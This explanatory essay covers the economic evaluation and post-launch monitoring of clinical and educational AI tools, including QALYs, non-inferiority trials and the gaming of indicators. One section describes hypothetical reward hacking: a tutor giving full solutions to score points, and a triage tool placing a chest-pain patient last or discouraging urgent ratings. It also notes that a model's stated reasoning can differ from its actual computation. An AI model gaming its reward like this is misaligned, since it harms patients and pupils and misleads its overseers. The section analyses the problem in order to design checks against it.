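The clinic may be unable to afford the tool even if its net benefit is positive. NICE's *Assessing resource impact process manual* separates effects on cash from effects on capacity, such as staff time. Even if staff used every hour well, the clinic would have to pay £70,000 and would receive almost none of the £87,500 in benefits as cash.

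### Counting the same benefit twice

Adding up benefits risks counting one of them twice. Suppose an AI alert brings forward treatment for 1,000 stroke patients by 11 minutes each. On the estimate given earlier, about ten more will be able to live independently. If independence is worth 2 QALYs to each, the patients gain 20 QALYs, valued at £500,000. An evaluator who then adds £20 for every minute saved, because delay destroys brain tissue, counts another £220,000 for the same recoveries.

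Speed should count as a separate benefit only for effects that the health measure leaves out. A patient who waits three weeks for a scan result may spend them worrying, and a faster result spares her this even if her treatment and recovery stay the same. To identify such effects, evaluators can assume that patients' health would be the same with the slower service, and add to the total only what patients would still gain from the faster one. NICE wants evaluators to explain such features of a service, including speed of diagnosis and convenience, and to quantify their value where possible.

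Staff time can be double-counted in the same way. If nurses use 150 freed hours to see more patients, the evaluator can value either the hours or the health gained by those patients, but not both. A prevented treatment failure may also save a return visit. If the 500 freed hours in the clinic example already include those visits, the evaluator cannot count their cost again as a separate saving. Drawing the chain from tool to benefit, as in the logic model described earlier, makes these overlaps easier to see, and each branch should contribute one amount to the total.

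### Objections to QALYs

The most serious objection is that QALYs undervalue the lives of disabled people. A treatment that gives ten more years of life gains 10 QALYs for someone whose quality score is 1, but only 6 for someone whose permanent disability puts her score at 0.6. Defenders reply that health services use QALYs to choose between treatments, not between patients, and that treatments which relieve disability score well. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection when a life-extending treatment is mainly for disabled people. One remedy is to count every added year of life as a full year, regardless of disability, and to use quality scores only for improvements in quality. But a treatment that both extends and improves life then gets no more credit than one that only extends it, so it seems best to report the results using both methods.

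With QALYs, a small gain for many people also counts the same as a large gain for a few. A program that spares 1,000 people a minor illness worth 0.01 QALYs each scores the same as one that gives a dying patient ten healthy years. Many people would help the dying patient first. NICE partly accepts this and gives extra weight to severe conditions, multiplying QALYs by 1.2 if patients stand to lose at least 85 per cent of their remaining healthy life and by 1.7 if they stand to lose at least 95 per cent, with alternative thresholds based on the number of QALYs lost. But it does not yet apply these weights to devices and digital products, and considers the weights unsuitable for diagnostics, so they will rarely raise an AI tool's score.

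Some critics say QALYs discriminate against older patients, who have fewer years left to gain. NICE normally gives every QALY equal weight regardless of who receives it, but any measure that counts years of life will favour the young when a treatment saves lives. Counting lives instead seems worse, because it would treat one more month of life and 50 more years as equal.

There is also a dispute about who should judge quality of life. People who have never used a wheelchair may rate life in one as worse than wheelchair users do. The usual reply is that patients describe their own health on the questionnaire, while the public, which pays for the service, decides how much each state of health should count. The choice of formula can still change the result. In 2026 NICE adopted a new one for a version of the questionnaire with five possible answers to each question instead of three. Lamb (2026)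 warns in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve quality of life without extending it. He was writing for the drug industry's trade association, which has an obvious interest, but someone should still check how much a treatment's measured benefit depends on the formula.

A threshold can also be wrong. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* defines net health benefit as the health a technology provides beyond what the same resources would have produced elsewhere. If other NHS services could produce a QALY for £15,000, the £62,500 spent on the invented tool would displace about 4.2 QALYs to gain 2.5. The government sets the threshold, and NICE states that the new range is also meant to support the life sciences industry, so £25,000 may not be what a QALY costs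 elsewhere in the NHS.

These objections are good reasons to report life-years, severity of illness and results for different groups alongside QALYs. They are weaker reasons to abandon QALYs, since any committee with a fixed budget has to compare pain relief with longer life somehow. Most of the objections hardly matter when the choice is between two tools that serve the same patients.

### Learning-adjusted years and cost per 0.1 SD

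The closest equivalent in education is the learning-adjusted year of schooling, which combines the time pupils spend in school with how much they learn there:

learning-adjusted years = years of schooling × learning compared with a high-performing school system

If pupils attend for ten years and learn 60 per cent as much as pupils in the high-performing system, they get six learning-adjusted years. An evaluator can therefore compare a programme that keeps pupils in school longer with an AI tutor that helps them learn more while they are there.

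A tutor's benefit in high-quality years is its gain in SD divided by the gain that pupils in the high-performing system make in a year. The 0.3 high-quality years reported for the Nigerian programme imply a benchmark of about 0.8 SD a year (0.238 ÷ 0.3). On the same benchmark, the Sierra Leone gain is also worth about 0.3 years and the Tennessee gain about 0.1. These figures are much smaller than the 1.5 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling, but they allow a fairer comparison between countries because the benchmark is the same everywhere.

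The benchmark is debatable, and the comparison between school systems depends on how the test is scaled. Suppose pupils in one country average 400 points on an international test and pupils in the best system average 625. The ratio is 0.64, so ten years of schooling count as 6.4. If the test's designers had subtracted 200 from every score, the averages would be 200 and 425, the ratio 0.47 and the total 4.7 years, although no pupil would know any less. Test scores have no natural zero, so neither answer is more correct. The measure also usually relies on one or two subjects, assumes that gains last, and leaves out other benefits of school such as friendships, meals and safety.

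Cost per 0.1 SD is simpler:

cost per 0.1 SD = cost per pupil ÷ effect in SD × 0.1

A tutor that costs £20 per pupil and raises scores by 0.08 SD costs £25 per 0.1 SD. If the interval around that effect runs from 0.01 to 0.15 SD, the cost per 0.1 SD could be from £13 to £200, so the figure should always appear with its range. Cost per 0.1 SD also does not show how much pupils gain. A £5 quiz app with an effect of 0.02 SD and a £50 tutor with an effect of 0.2 SD both cost £25 per 0.1 SD, but a school can't expect ten copies of the app to produce ten times the learning.

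The measure does not distinguish a gain on a narrow test that follows the tutor's own lessons from a gain on a broad exam, or a gain that fades by summer from one that lasts. It is most useful for comparing options for the same pupils, on the same later test taken without help, with teachers' time and devices included in the cost. A head teacher can use it to compare the tutor with what she would otherwise buy, such as a teaching assistant for small groups. But schools have no agreed threshold like NICE's, so she needs another way to decide whether either is worth the money.

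### Showing that a cheaper or faster service is not worse

When a new service's main advantage is lower cost or greater speed, an organisation may only hope that it will be as good as the old one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new service is worse by more than a margin set in advance, because no trial can prove that two services are exactly equal. The new service passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

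Suppose a clinic wants to replace nurses' follow-up calls with an AI phone service that saves £5 per patient. Treatment now fails for 2 per cent of patients, and the clinic sets a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point for any increase. A large trial finds a failure rate of 2.3 per cent with the AI, with an interval for the increase from 0.05 to 0.55 points. The service passes because the upper limit of 0.55 is below the margin. But the whole interval is above zero, so the trial also found that the AI is worse. The best estimate is 300 more failures a year among 100,000 patients. The supplier could still advertise the service as "non-inferior".

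The clinic could have worked out beforehand that a margin of one percentage point was too loose. At £1,250 per failure, as in the earlier example, a saving of £50,000 per 10,000 patients pays for 40 more failures, or 0.4 percentage points. The service would not have met that margin. Even 0.4 points is generous, because the clinic would be no better off at that margin, and the calculation leaves out the cost of treating the failures.

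A looser margin allows a smaller trial. If the two services are truly equal, a trial with a one-point margin needs about 3,100 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of passing, while a trial with a margin of 0.4 points needs about 19,200. A clinic that can't run the larger trial should admit that it doesn't know whether the service is safe enough, instead of widening the margin to make the trial smaller.

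A margin given as a percentage of a small rate can be hard to judge. The Swedish breast screening trial allowed interval cancers to rise by up to 20 per cent, which would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women from a rate of 1.76 per 1,000. Women invited for screening would probably find the absolute number easier to judge than the percentage.

Intention-to-treat analysis, normally the cautious choice, can make a harmful service look safe. If a tool raises failures by one percentage point among patients whose clinicians use it, but clinicians use it for only 30 per cent of patients, the average increase across everyone assigned to it is 0.3 points. A harmful tool would therefore pass most easily in a careless trial where clinicians hardly used it. Researchers should report how much clinicians used the tool, and analyse the patients for whom it was used as planned as well as everyone assigned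 to it.

Small losses can add up when an organisation replaces its software repeatedly. If each of five new versions is worse than the last by 0.4 percentage points, the failure rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, even though each version stayed within the margin. Comparing every version with the original service, or setting a fixed upper limit on failures, prevents this.

NICE uses a shorter economic evaluation, called cost comparison, for technologies that are likely to be at least as good for patients and no more expensive. It ideally wants a non-inferiority or equivalence trial with an appropriate margin. For a test that rules out disease sooner but is no more accurate, the evaluation can focus on the effects on the health system. A slightly worse service can still be worth choosing if it frees enough resources, as NICE recognised in an older manual (*Assessing cost effectiveness*). If a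 service loses one QALY and saves £100,000, its net benefit at £25,000 per QALY is £75,000. A clinic that chooses such a service should say openly that it is accepting worse care for some patients to fund better care elsewhere, and make sure the money goes there.

### Economic evaluations of clinical AI

Published economic evaluations of clinical AI are overwhelmingly favourable. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 evaluations of AI for people aged 50 and over. In 21 of them AI saved money, and in another 17 it cost no more than the researchers thought its benefits were worth. One of the two unfavourable results was for a robotic seal for people with dementia, which cost much more than a plush toy and improved their health only slightly more. The other was for eye screening in a place where human graders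 were cheap.

A success rate of 95 per cent is hard to reconcile with the clinical trials described earlier, several of which found no clear benefit to patients. The difference arises largely because most of these evaluations are models, not trials. A typical model starts with a program's accuracy, assumes that finding more disease leads to earlier treatment, and estimates the years of life gained. Gao and colleagues found that 21 of the 40 studies did not report checking their model against other data. Of the 32 evaluations of screening or diagnosis, only six took the cost of the AI from a trial. Others used assumptions, expert opinion or manufacturers' prices, and two assumed that the AI cost nothing, because the software was open source or its cost seemed negligible.

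An earlier review better shows the size of the claimed benefits. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covered 48 evaluations published up to 2023 of AI that tailors care to individual patients. AI was cost-saving or cost-effective in 89 per cent of the main results. The median gain was 0.006 QALYs per person, or about two days of full health, and the median saving was $26. Small gains can be worthwhile when a program costs $10 per patient, but a small error in the model can also eliminate them.

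The benefit depends on clinicians acting on the AI's advice, but only 6 of the 50 analyses in the review allowed for clinicians ignoring it. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed the advice in just a fifth of the red alerts that the panel examined. Modelling the trial as if they always followed it would have greatly overstated the effect.

Net benefit also depended on the comparison, and was $665 lower per person when researchers compared AI with the best alternative instead of usual care. Zhang and colleagues express concern that commercially funded studies reported a net benefit $248 higher than publicly funded ones. The interval runs from $972 lower to $1,469 higher, so the difference is almost no evidence of bias, although there are good reasons to look for it.

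El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, examined 19 studies and concluded that missing indirect and infrastructure costs may have made AI look better value than it is. They also suggest that models exaggerate the benefits by ignoring how AI systems learn over time. That seems backwards if the systems improve, because the models would then underestimate the benefits. They would overestimate the benefits if a program became less accurate as patients or equipment changed.

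The CHEERS-AI reporting standard is meant to make such problems visible. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* extends an existing checklist for economic evaluations so that readers can see what the AI does and reproduce the analysis. HTN's *NICE launches reporting standards and tool for evaluations of AI technologies* reports that NICE developed the standard after a review found problems with input data, conflicts of interest and unclear descriptions of the AI.

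The standard covers how researchers report a study but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, gives little detailed guidance on how to conduct one. A paper could follow the standard in full and still state, as an assumption, that every doctor follows every alert. A hospital that reads such a paper can at least replace that assumption with the rate at which its own doctors follow alerts, and recalculate the net benefit before it signs a contract.

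## Checking the indicators once they guide behaviour

After a hospital signs a contract for an AI tool, it usually keeps using the indicators from the evaluation. It may use them to set the supplier's pay or rank its clinics, or let the supplier train the next version of the software to improve them. The supplier and the clinics can then gain from a better score even if patients don't benefit. Goodhart's law describes this problem in general terms, but each indicator can be improved without the intended benefit in different ways, and detecting them takes different checks.

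### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November of that year. The states adjusted for how ill the patients were, but surgeons learn things from examining a patient that no database records. They could therefore improve their figures by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

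Suppose 1,000 people need the operation. Of these, 800 are moderately ill, and 2 per cent of them die after surgery. The other 200 are very ill, and 20 per cent of them die with surgery and 40 per cent without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 56 people die and the published death rate is 5.6 per cent. If they refuse the very ill, the published rate falls to 2 per cent, but 96 people die.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using the records of about 1.77 million older people who went into hospital with a heart attack. Because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, this group includes the patients they turned away.

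After the report cards were introduced, the people who had bypass operations in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to bypass patients in other states. Their hospital spending in the year before the operation, a sign of earlier illness, fell by 4 to 5 per cent, with no such fall among heart attack patients as a whole. Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital in the previous year had more bypass operations and did slightly better. Patients who had been in hospital that year had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, which open an artery with a balloon, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Average hospital spending per patient rose by about 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

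There is also evidence that report cards improved care. Earlier studies of New York found large improvements after publication. Poorly rated hospitals changed how they worked, and highly rated ones gained patients. Those studies mostly looked at people who had the operation, so selection could explain some of the improvement, as in the example above. But Dranove and colleagues also found that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that found both selection and better quality when states published the results. Dranove and colleagues' data end about two years after Pennsylvania's first report card, which is too soon to capture slow improvements in surgical teams.

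Keeping the results secret would have prevented those improvements. It seems better to change the denominator. A hospital that rewards a team for the results of an AI-guided treatment should count everyone with the condition, including people whom the team or the software excluded as unsuitable.

### Teachers who changed the answers

In Chicago, some teachers raised their pupils' scores by altering the answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) examined every answer that the city's pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave in a standard test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes that showed both of two signs of cheating. The first was a sharp rise in scores followed by unusually small gains, or a fall, the next year. The second was a strange pattern of answers, such as identical blocks across many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

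Strange answers and leaps in scores can each arise by chance. In most classes the two were almost unrelated, but in the classes with the strangest answers, leaps in scores were far more common than expected from the overall pattern. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators had cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year, or about 200 classes. The method cannot detect subtler help, such as extra time, so the true share is probably higher.

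Cheating also increased when the stakes rose. In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils, but not in classes of average or stronger pupils, who were unlikely to miss the minimum.

NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) describes how Chicago investigated suspected cheating by teachers in spring 2002 by retesting 117 classes under close supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by the equivalent of more than a full school year. Classes with large gains but normal answers rose slightly in reading, and a randomly chosen group fell slightly. The random group showed how much of the fall to expect on any retest. Including the classes with large gains but normal answers also cleared teachers whose pupils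 really had improved.

An AI tutor can raise pupils' scores by giving them the answers while they work, so its supplier doesn't need to alter answer sheets. A supervised retest with new questions exposes both practices equally well.

### The four-hour target

England's emergency departments have four hours to admit, discharge or transfer each patient. The target applied to 98 per cent of patients from 2004 and to 95 per cent from 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, compared with the roughly $140 it earned from an average visit.

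Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a huge spike in departures just before the four-hour mark, which did not appear in data from a large American hospital. Fewer than 1 per cent of the records looked wrong in a test for times invented by staff, which relies on people's tendency to favour certain final digits when they make up times.

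All English hospitals had the target, so there was no comparison group. Gruber and colleagues assumed that the target had not affected visits shorter than about three hours or longer than about six hours and 40 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to those visits to estimate how many patients would have left at each time in between without the target. Comparing this estimate with actual departures suggests that the target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. Many of the extra patients admitted had little treatment on the ward, which suggests that they were admitted to meet the target. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 per cent.

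Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among the affected patients. The size of the reduction varied between groups of patients with how much the target had shortened their waits, not with how much it had raised admissions, so shorter waits probably saved the lives. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost per QALY was broadly in line with the £20,000 to £30,000 that the NHS then paid for treatments.

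These estimates are reliable only if the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer. If staff hurried mainly the healthier ones, the true fall in deaths was smaller than estimated. Patients' ages and other recorded characteristics show little sign of this, though doctors see more than the records contain. On balance, the target was worth having even though it distorted medical decisions, but a manager who had seen only the spike might have scrapped it.

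The same indicator works less well now that hospitals are far from meeting the target. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), hospitals last met the standard of 95 per cent of patients within four hours in 2013–14, and reached 74.9 per cent in 2025–26. The share of patients who stayed 12 hours or more rose from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to about 10 per cent. Once a patient has passed four hours, the target gives staff no further reason to hurry. The auditors attribute the long waits mainly to full wards and slow discharges, so the target may have contributed little to them. However, the four-hour figure does not distinguish a 12-hour stay from one just over four hours.

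Suppose a department sees 1,000 patients and is scored on the share who leave within a time limit. Getting 30 of them out 15 minutes earlier, so that they just meet the limit, raises the score by three percentage points and saves 7.5 hours of waiting in total. Cutting the waits of 30 others from 20 hours to ten saves 300 hours but leaves the score unchanged. A news summary on pslhub, a patient safety site, reports that NHS England encouraged hospitals to concentrate on children, less sick patients and "near miss" breaches as the deadline for an interim target of 78 per cent approached.

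Most of the interim targets apply only to March, and NHS England has offered money for good results in that month. *Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025), written for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), examines the £150 million scheme of 2024–25. One hospital trust went from 67.1 per cent in February to 88.4 per cent in March. Three trusts that had surged into the top ten dropped out again in April. Trusts could also raise their figure by including patients from minor injury units, without changing anything in the main department. Boothman and colleagues suspect short-term gaming, but they accept that the national changes were within normal variation, and waits usually shorten as winter ends. *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (RCEM, 2026) reports that hospitals reached 77.1 per cent in March 2026, when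 another £80 million was on offer.

### Supervision cut because the tool seems to cope

When a tool saves staff time, managers may be tempted to remove the people who keep it safe. There is less evidence on this, because most trials of AI scribes and tutors left staffing unchanged. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, is a useful exception because it reduced the amount of reading radiologists did and also measured how many cancers screening missed. A manager who looks only at labour cost may not track missed cancers.

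A company whose human tutors approve AI-drafted messages, as in the LearnLM trial, might double the number of chats each tutor handles. The labour cost of each chat would halve. If the share of drafts that tutors approve unchanged also rose from 76 to 90 per cent, the drafts might have improved or, as noted earlier, the tutors might have stopped reading them properly.

The company can find out by planting drafts that contain known errors and blocking them before they reach pupils. Say tutors catch 45 of 50 planted errors before the change and 30 of 50 afterwards. If 4 per cent of 10,000 weekly drafts contain a serious error, the number that gets through has risen from 40 a week to 160. Ordinary error reports might not reveal this because staff make many of them, so a service with fewer staff may record fewer errors while making more.

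A cut can also look harmless because something else is limiting the service. The National Audit Office found that the number of hospital doctors in England rose by 34 per cent between March 2021 and March 2025 without a proportionate improvement in emergency waits. Doctors can matter even when changing their number has little effect on waits. If patients are waiting for a free bed, extra doctors can't shorten the queue much, and losing a few may not lengthen it until beds become available.

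### Software trained to improve an indicator

Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, describe the general problem as a gap between what designers specify and what they want. The gap is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where software tries different actions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The software can exploit a badly designed score without intending to cheat.

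A hypothetical AI tutor earns a point whenever a pupil answers the current question correctly. It can reply to a stuck pupil in three ways, with these invented results.

| Reply | Pupils who then answer correctly | Pupils who solve a similar question alone a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a guiding question | 60% | 50% |
| Shows the first step | 75% | 45% |
| Gives the full solution | 98% | 30% |

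Training will push the tutor towards full solutions, because they earn the most points and the score does not reflect the right-hand column. If the developers forbid it to state the answer, it may learn to work through the same problem with one number changed, which lets pupils copy the method without understanding it. If it also chooses the questions, it can pick easy ones. Rewarding the tutor for how well the pupil answers unaided a week later is much better, although it could then gain by drilling pupils on the questions most likely to appear, so the developers would need new questions for each test. The Turkish experiment with GPT Base suggests that the pattern in the table is realistic, though nobody had trained that chatbot on pupils' marks.

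A triage tool has even more ways to improve its score. Suppose ten patients arrive together at a clinic with one doctor. Nine have minor problems that take ten minutes each, and the tenth has chest pain and needs an hour. The average wait is 90 minutes if the doctor sees the patient with chest pain first, and 45 minutes if she sees that patient last. Software rewarded for a low average wait will therefore learn to put the patient with chest pain last.

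Even if the designers had patients seen in order of urgency, the tool could still shorten the queue by rating fewer patients as urgent and advising more of them to stay at home. It could also ask so many questions that some people give up and are not counted in the average.

These examples come from reasoning about incentives, not from real products. The best-documented case in health care is the program described earlier, which used predicted spending to rank patients by need. That program did not learn from the effects of its own decisions. A tutor or triage tool that learns from such effects could end up much further from what its buyers want.

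Asking the software to explain its choices is a weak safeguard. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer, and they want outsiders to audit the process instead. For a triage tool, the auditors would need to follow up with the people it sent home.

### Loss of skill

Some harms appear only after people have used a tool for a while. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI program that marks possible growths on screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced the program.

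The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average, so they had already learned to work alone.

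The study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other differences probably remain. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and it is unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The study also had no comparison clinics without the program, so it could not establish what would have happened anyway. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

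Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have become less watchful on days when the program was off. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such a program was running. Either way, the finding is concerning, but one study of this kind cannot establish it.

If using AI lowers doctors' unaided detection rate, trials of these programs could overstate the gain over the doctors' original performance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose the same doctors worked in both groups of a trial, and using AI had already lowered their unaided rate by six points. A measured gain of 8.1 points would then be only 2.1 points above their original rate. Nobody has shown that this happened, and to check, researchers would need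 to find out which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often people work without the tool. If AI really adds 8.1 points and is running in 95 per cent of examinations, a six-point loss in the other 5 per cent reduces the average gain only to 7.4 points. A clinic with a reliable program might accept that. The loss matters more when staff have to notice the AI's mistakes, because they then need the skill even while the AI is running. It matters far more for a school, which is usually trying to teach unaided ability.

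### Updates, new patients and fading use

A trial tests only one version of a product, so when the supplier replaces the underlying model, the buyer can run the new version on a fixed set of old cases with known answers before using it on anyone. The supplier should not have these cases, because it could train on them. The buyer needs to compare results on individual cases as well as total scores. If the old version got 450 of 500 cases right and the new one gets 455, the update may have fixed 35 errors and introduced 30. A clinician should look at those 30, because they may share a feature such as the patient's age or language.

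The mix of patients changes as well. Suppose a program catches 90 per cent of people with a condition and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. In a specialist clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the condition, 1,000 patients produce 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones. If the hospital extends the program to a general clinic where 2 per cent have it, 1,000 patients produce 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones. The program's error rates are the same in both clinics, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from 67 to 27 per cent, and staff who keep checking false alarms may start to ignore all alerts.

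Use often fades after the launch, and the average among remaining users can hide this. Suppose 60 of 100 clinicians use a scribe at first and each saves ten minutes a day, which averages six minutes across all 100. A year later only the 20 keenest still use it, and they save 15 minutes each. A report on active users would show a 50 per cent improvement, even though the average across all 100 clinicians has halved to three minutes.

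### A routine for the years after launch

The checks below cover one another's gaps, so a hospital or school needs some version of each.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired indicators | Gains made at the expense of something else | Harm that neither indicator covers |
| A retained comparison group | Outside changes that look like effects of the tool | Harm that reaches both groups |
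| Periodic unaided tests | Loss of skill, and pupils who depend on the tutor | Mistakes that people make only with the tool |
| Random audit of records | Altered or invented entries, and advice nobody checked | Harm that leaves no trace in the evidence |
| Stopping rules written in advance | Delay and excuses after bad results | Anything the other checks did not measure |

Each indicator should be paired with the one most likely to get worse if people chase the first. Surgeons' death rates should be paired with deaths among everyone with the condition, and the share of patients who leave within four hours with the share who wait more than 12. Homework marks should be paired with a supervised test, and labour cost per chat with the share of planted errors that staff catch. Boothman and colleagues recommend paying four-hour bonuses only to hospitals that also control their 12-hour waits, and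 judging results over quarters and years instead of a single month. Both changes would make a brief push at the end of the year less profitable.

**The comparison group.** A network could keep the tool switched off in a randomly chosen tenth of its clinics. If clinics took turns instead, which seems fairer, one that had just given up the tool might perform worse than one that had never had it. Comparing both kinds of clinic with those that use the tool would help separate its benefit from any loss of skill. Staff in the comparison group may also use AI of their own. Maw and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of hospital doctors said they used AI in their clinical work, mostly without their hospital's involvement. The network should ask staff about this regularly, or it may conclude that its tool does nothing when it has only compared it with another AI tool. Once the benefit is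 well established, withholding the tool becomes hard to justify, and the network can shrink the comparison group.

**Unaided tests.** Schools can use the supervised questions on old topics described earlier. A clinic can switch the program off on randomly chosen days, if ordinary care without it is acceptable, and compare the results with those from before the launch. One clinic will rarely have enough cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, it would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period, more than the four Polish clinics combined had after they introduced AI. Several clinics could pool their results, or doctors could review a shared set of recorded examinations without AI.

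A random audit does not need a large sample to find a common problem. If 3 per cent of AI-written notes contain an invented symptom, a random sample of 100 notes has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Auditors can compare each note with a recording or test results, as in the billing check described earlier, and use the same comparison for both checks. Chicago's approach is a good model because it retested suspicious classes alongside a random sample. The random sample shows how common the problem is, and the targeted retests can catch a few bad offenders that random selection may miss.

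Each stopping rule needs a measure, a limit, a date for checking it and an action. A hospital might pause a triage tool if the share of patients sent home who return as emergencies within three days is more than one percentage point higher than in the comparison clinics. It might also return to the previous version if an update misses more than 5 per cent of the urgent cases in the fixed set.

Checking more often makes false alarms more likely, as does testing many indicators. A harmless tool with a 5 per cent chance of failing each independent monthly check has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year. Lowering the monthly chance to 0.4 per cent keeps the yearly chance near 5 per cent, but real harm then takes longer to confirm. A reasonable compromise is for a first bad result to trigger an immediate audit and a second to stop the tool. One death that auditors attribute to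 the tool's advice should be enough to pause it.

Someone other than the manager who bought the tool should have the authority to stop it. The hospital also has to be able to work without it. If the hospital has let go of the nurses who used to do triage, or they have not done it unaided for two years, switching the tool off could be more dangerous than leaving it on. Running an occasional shift without the tool, with extra staff on hand, shows whether the hospital could follow a rule to stop using it.
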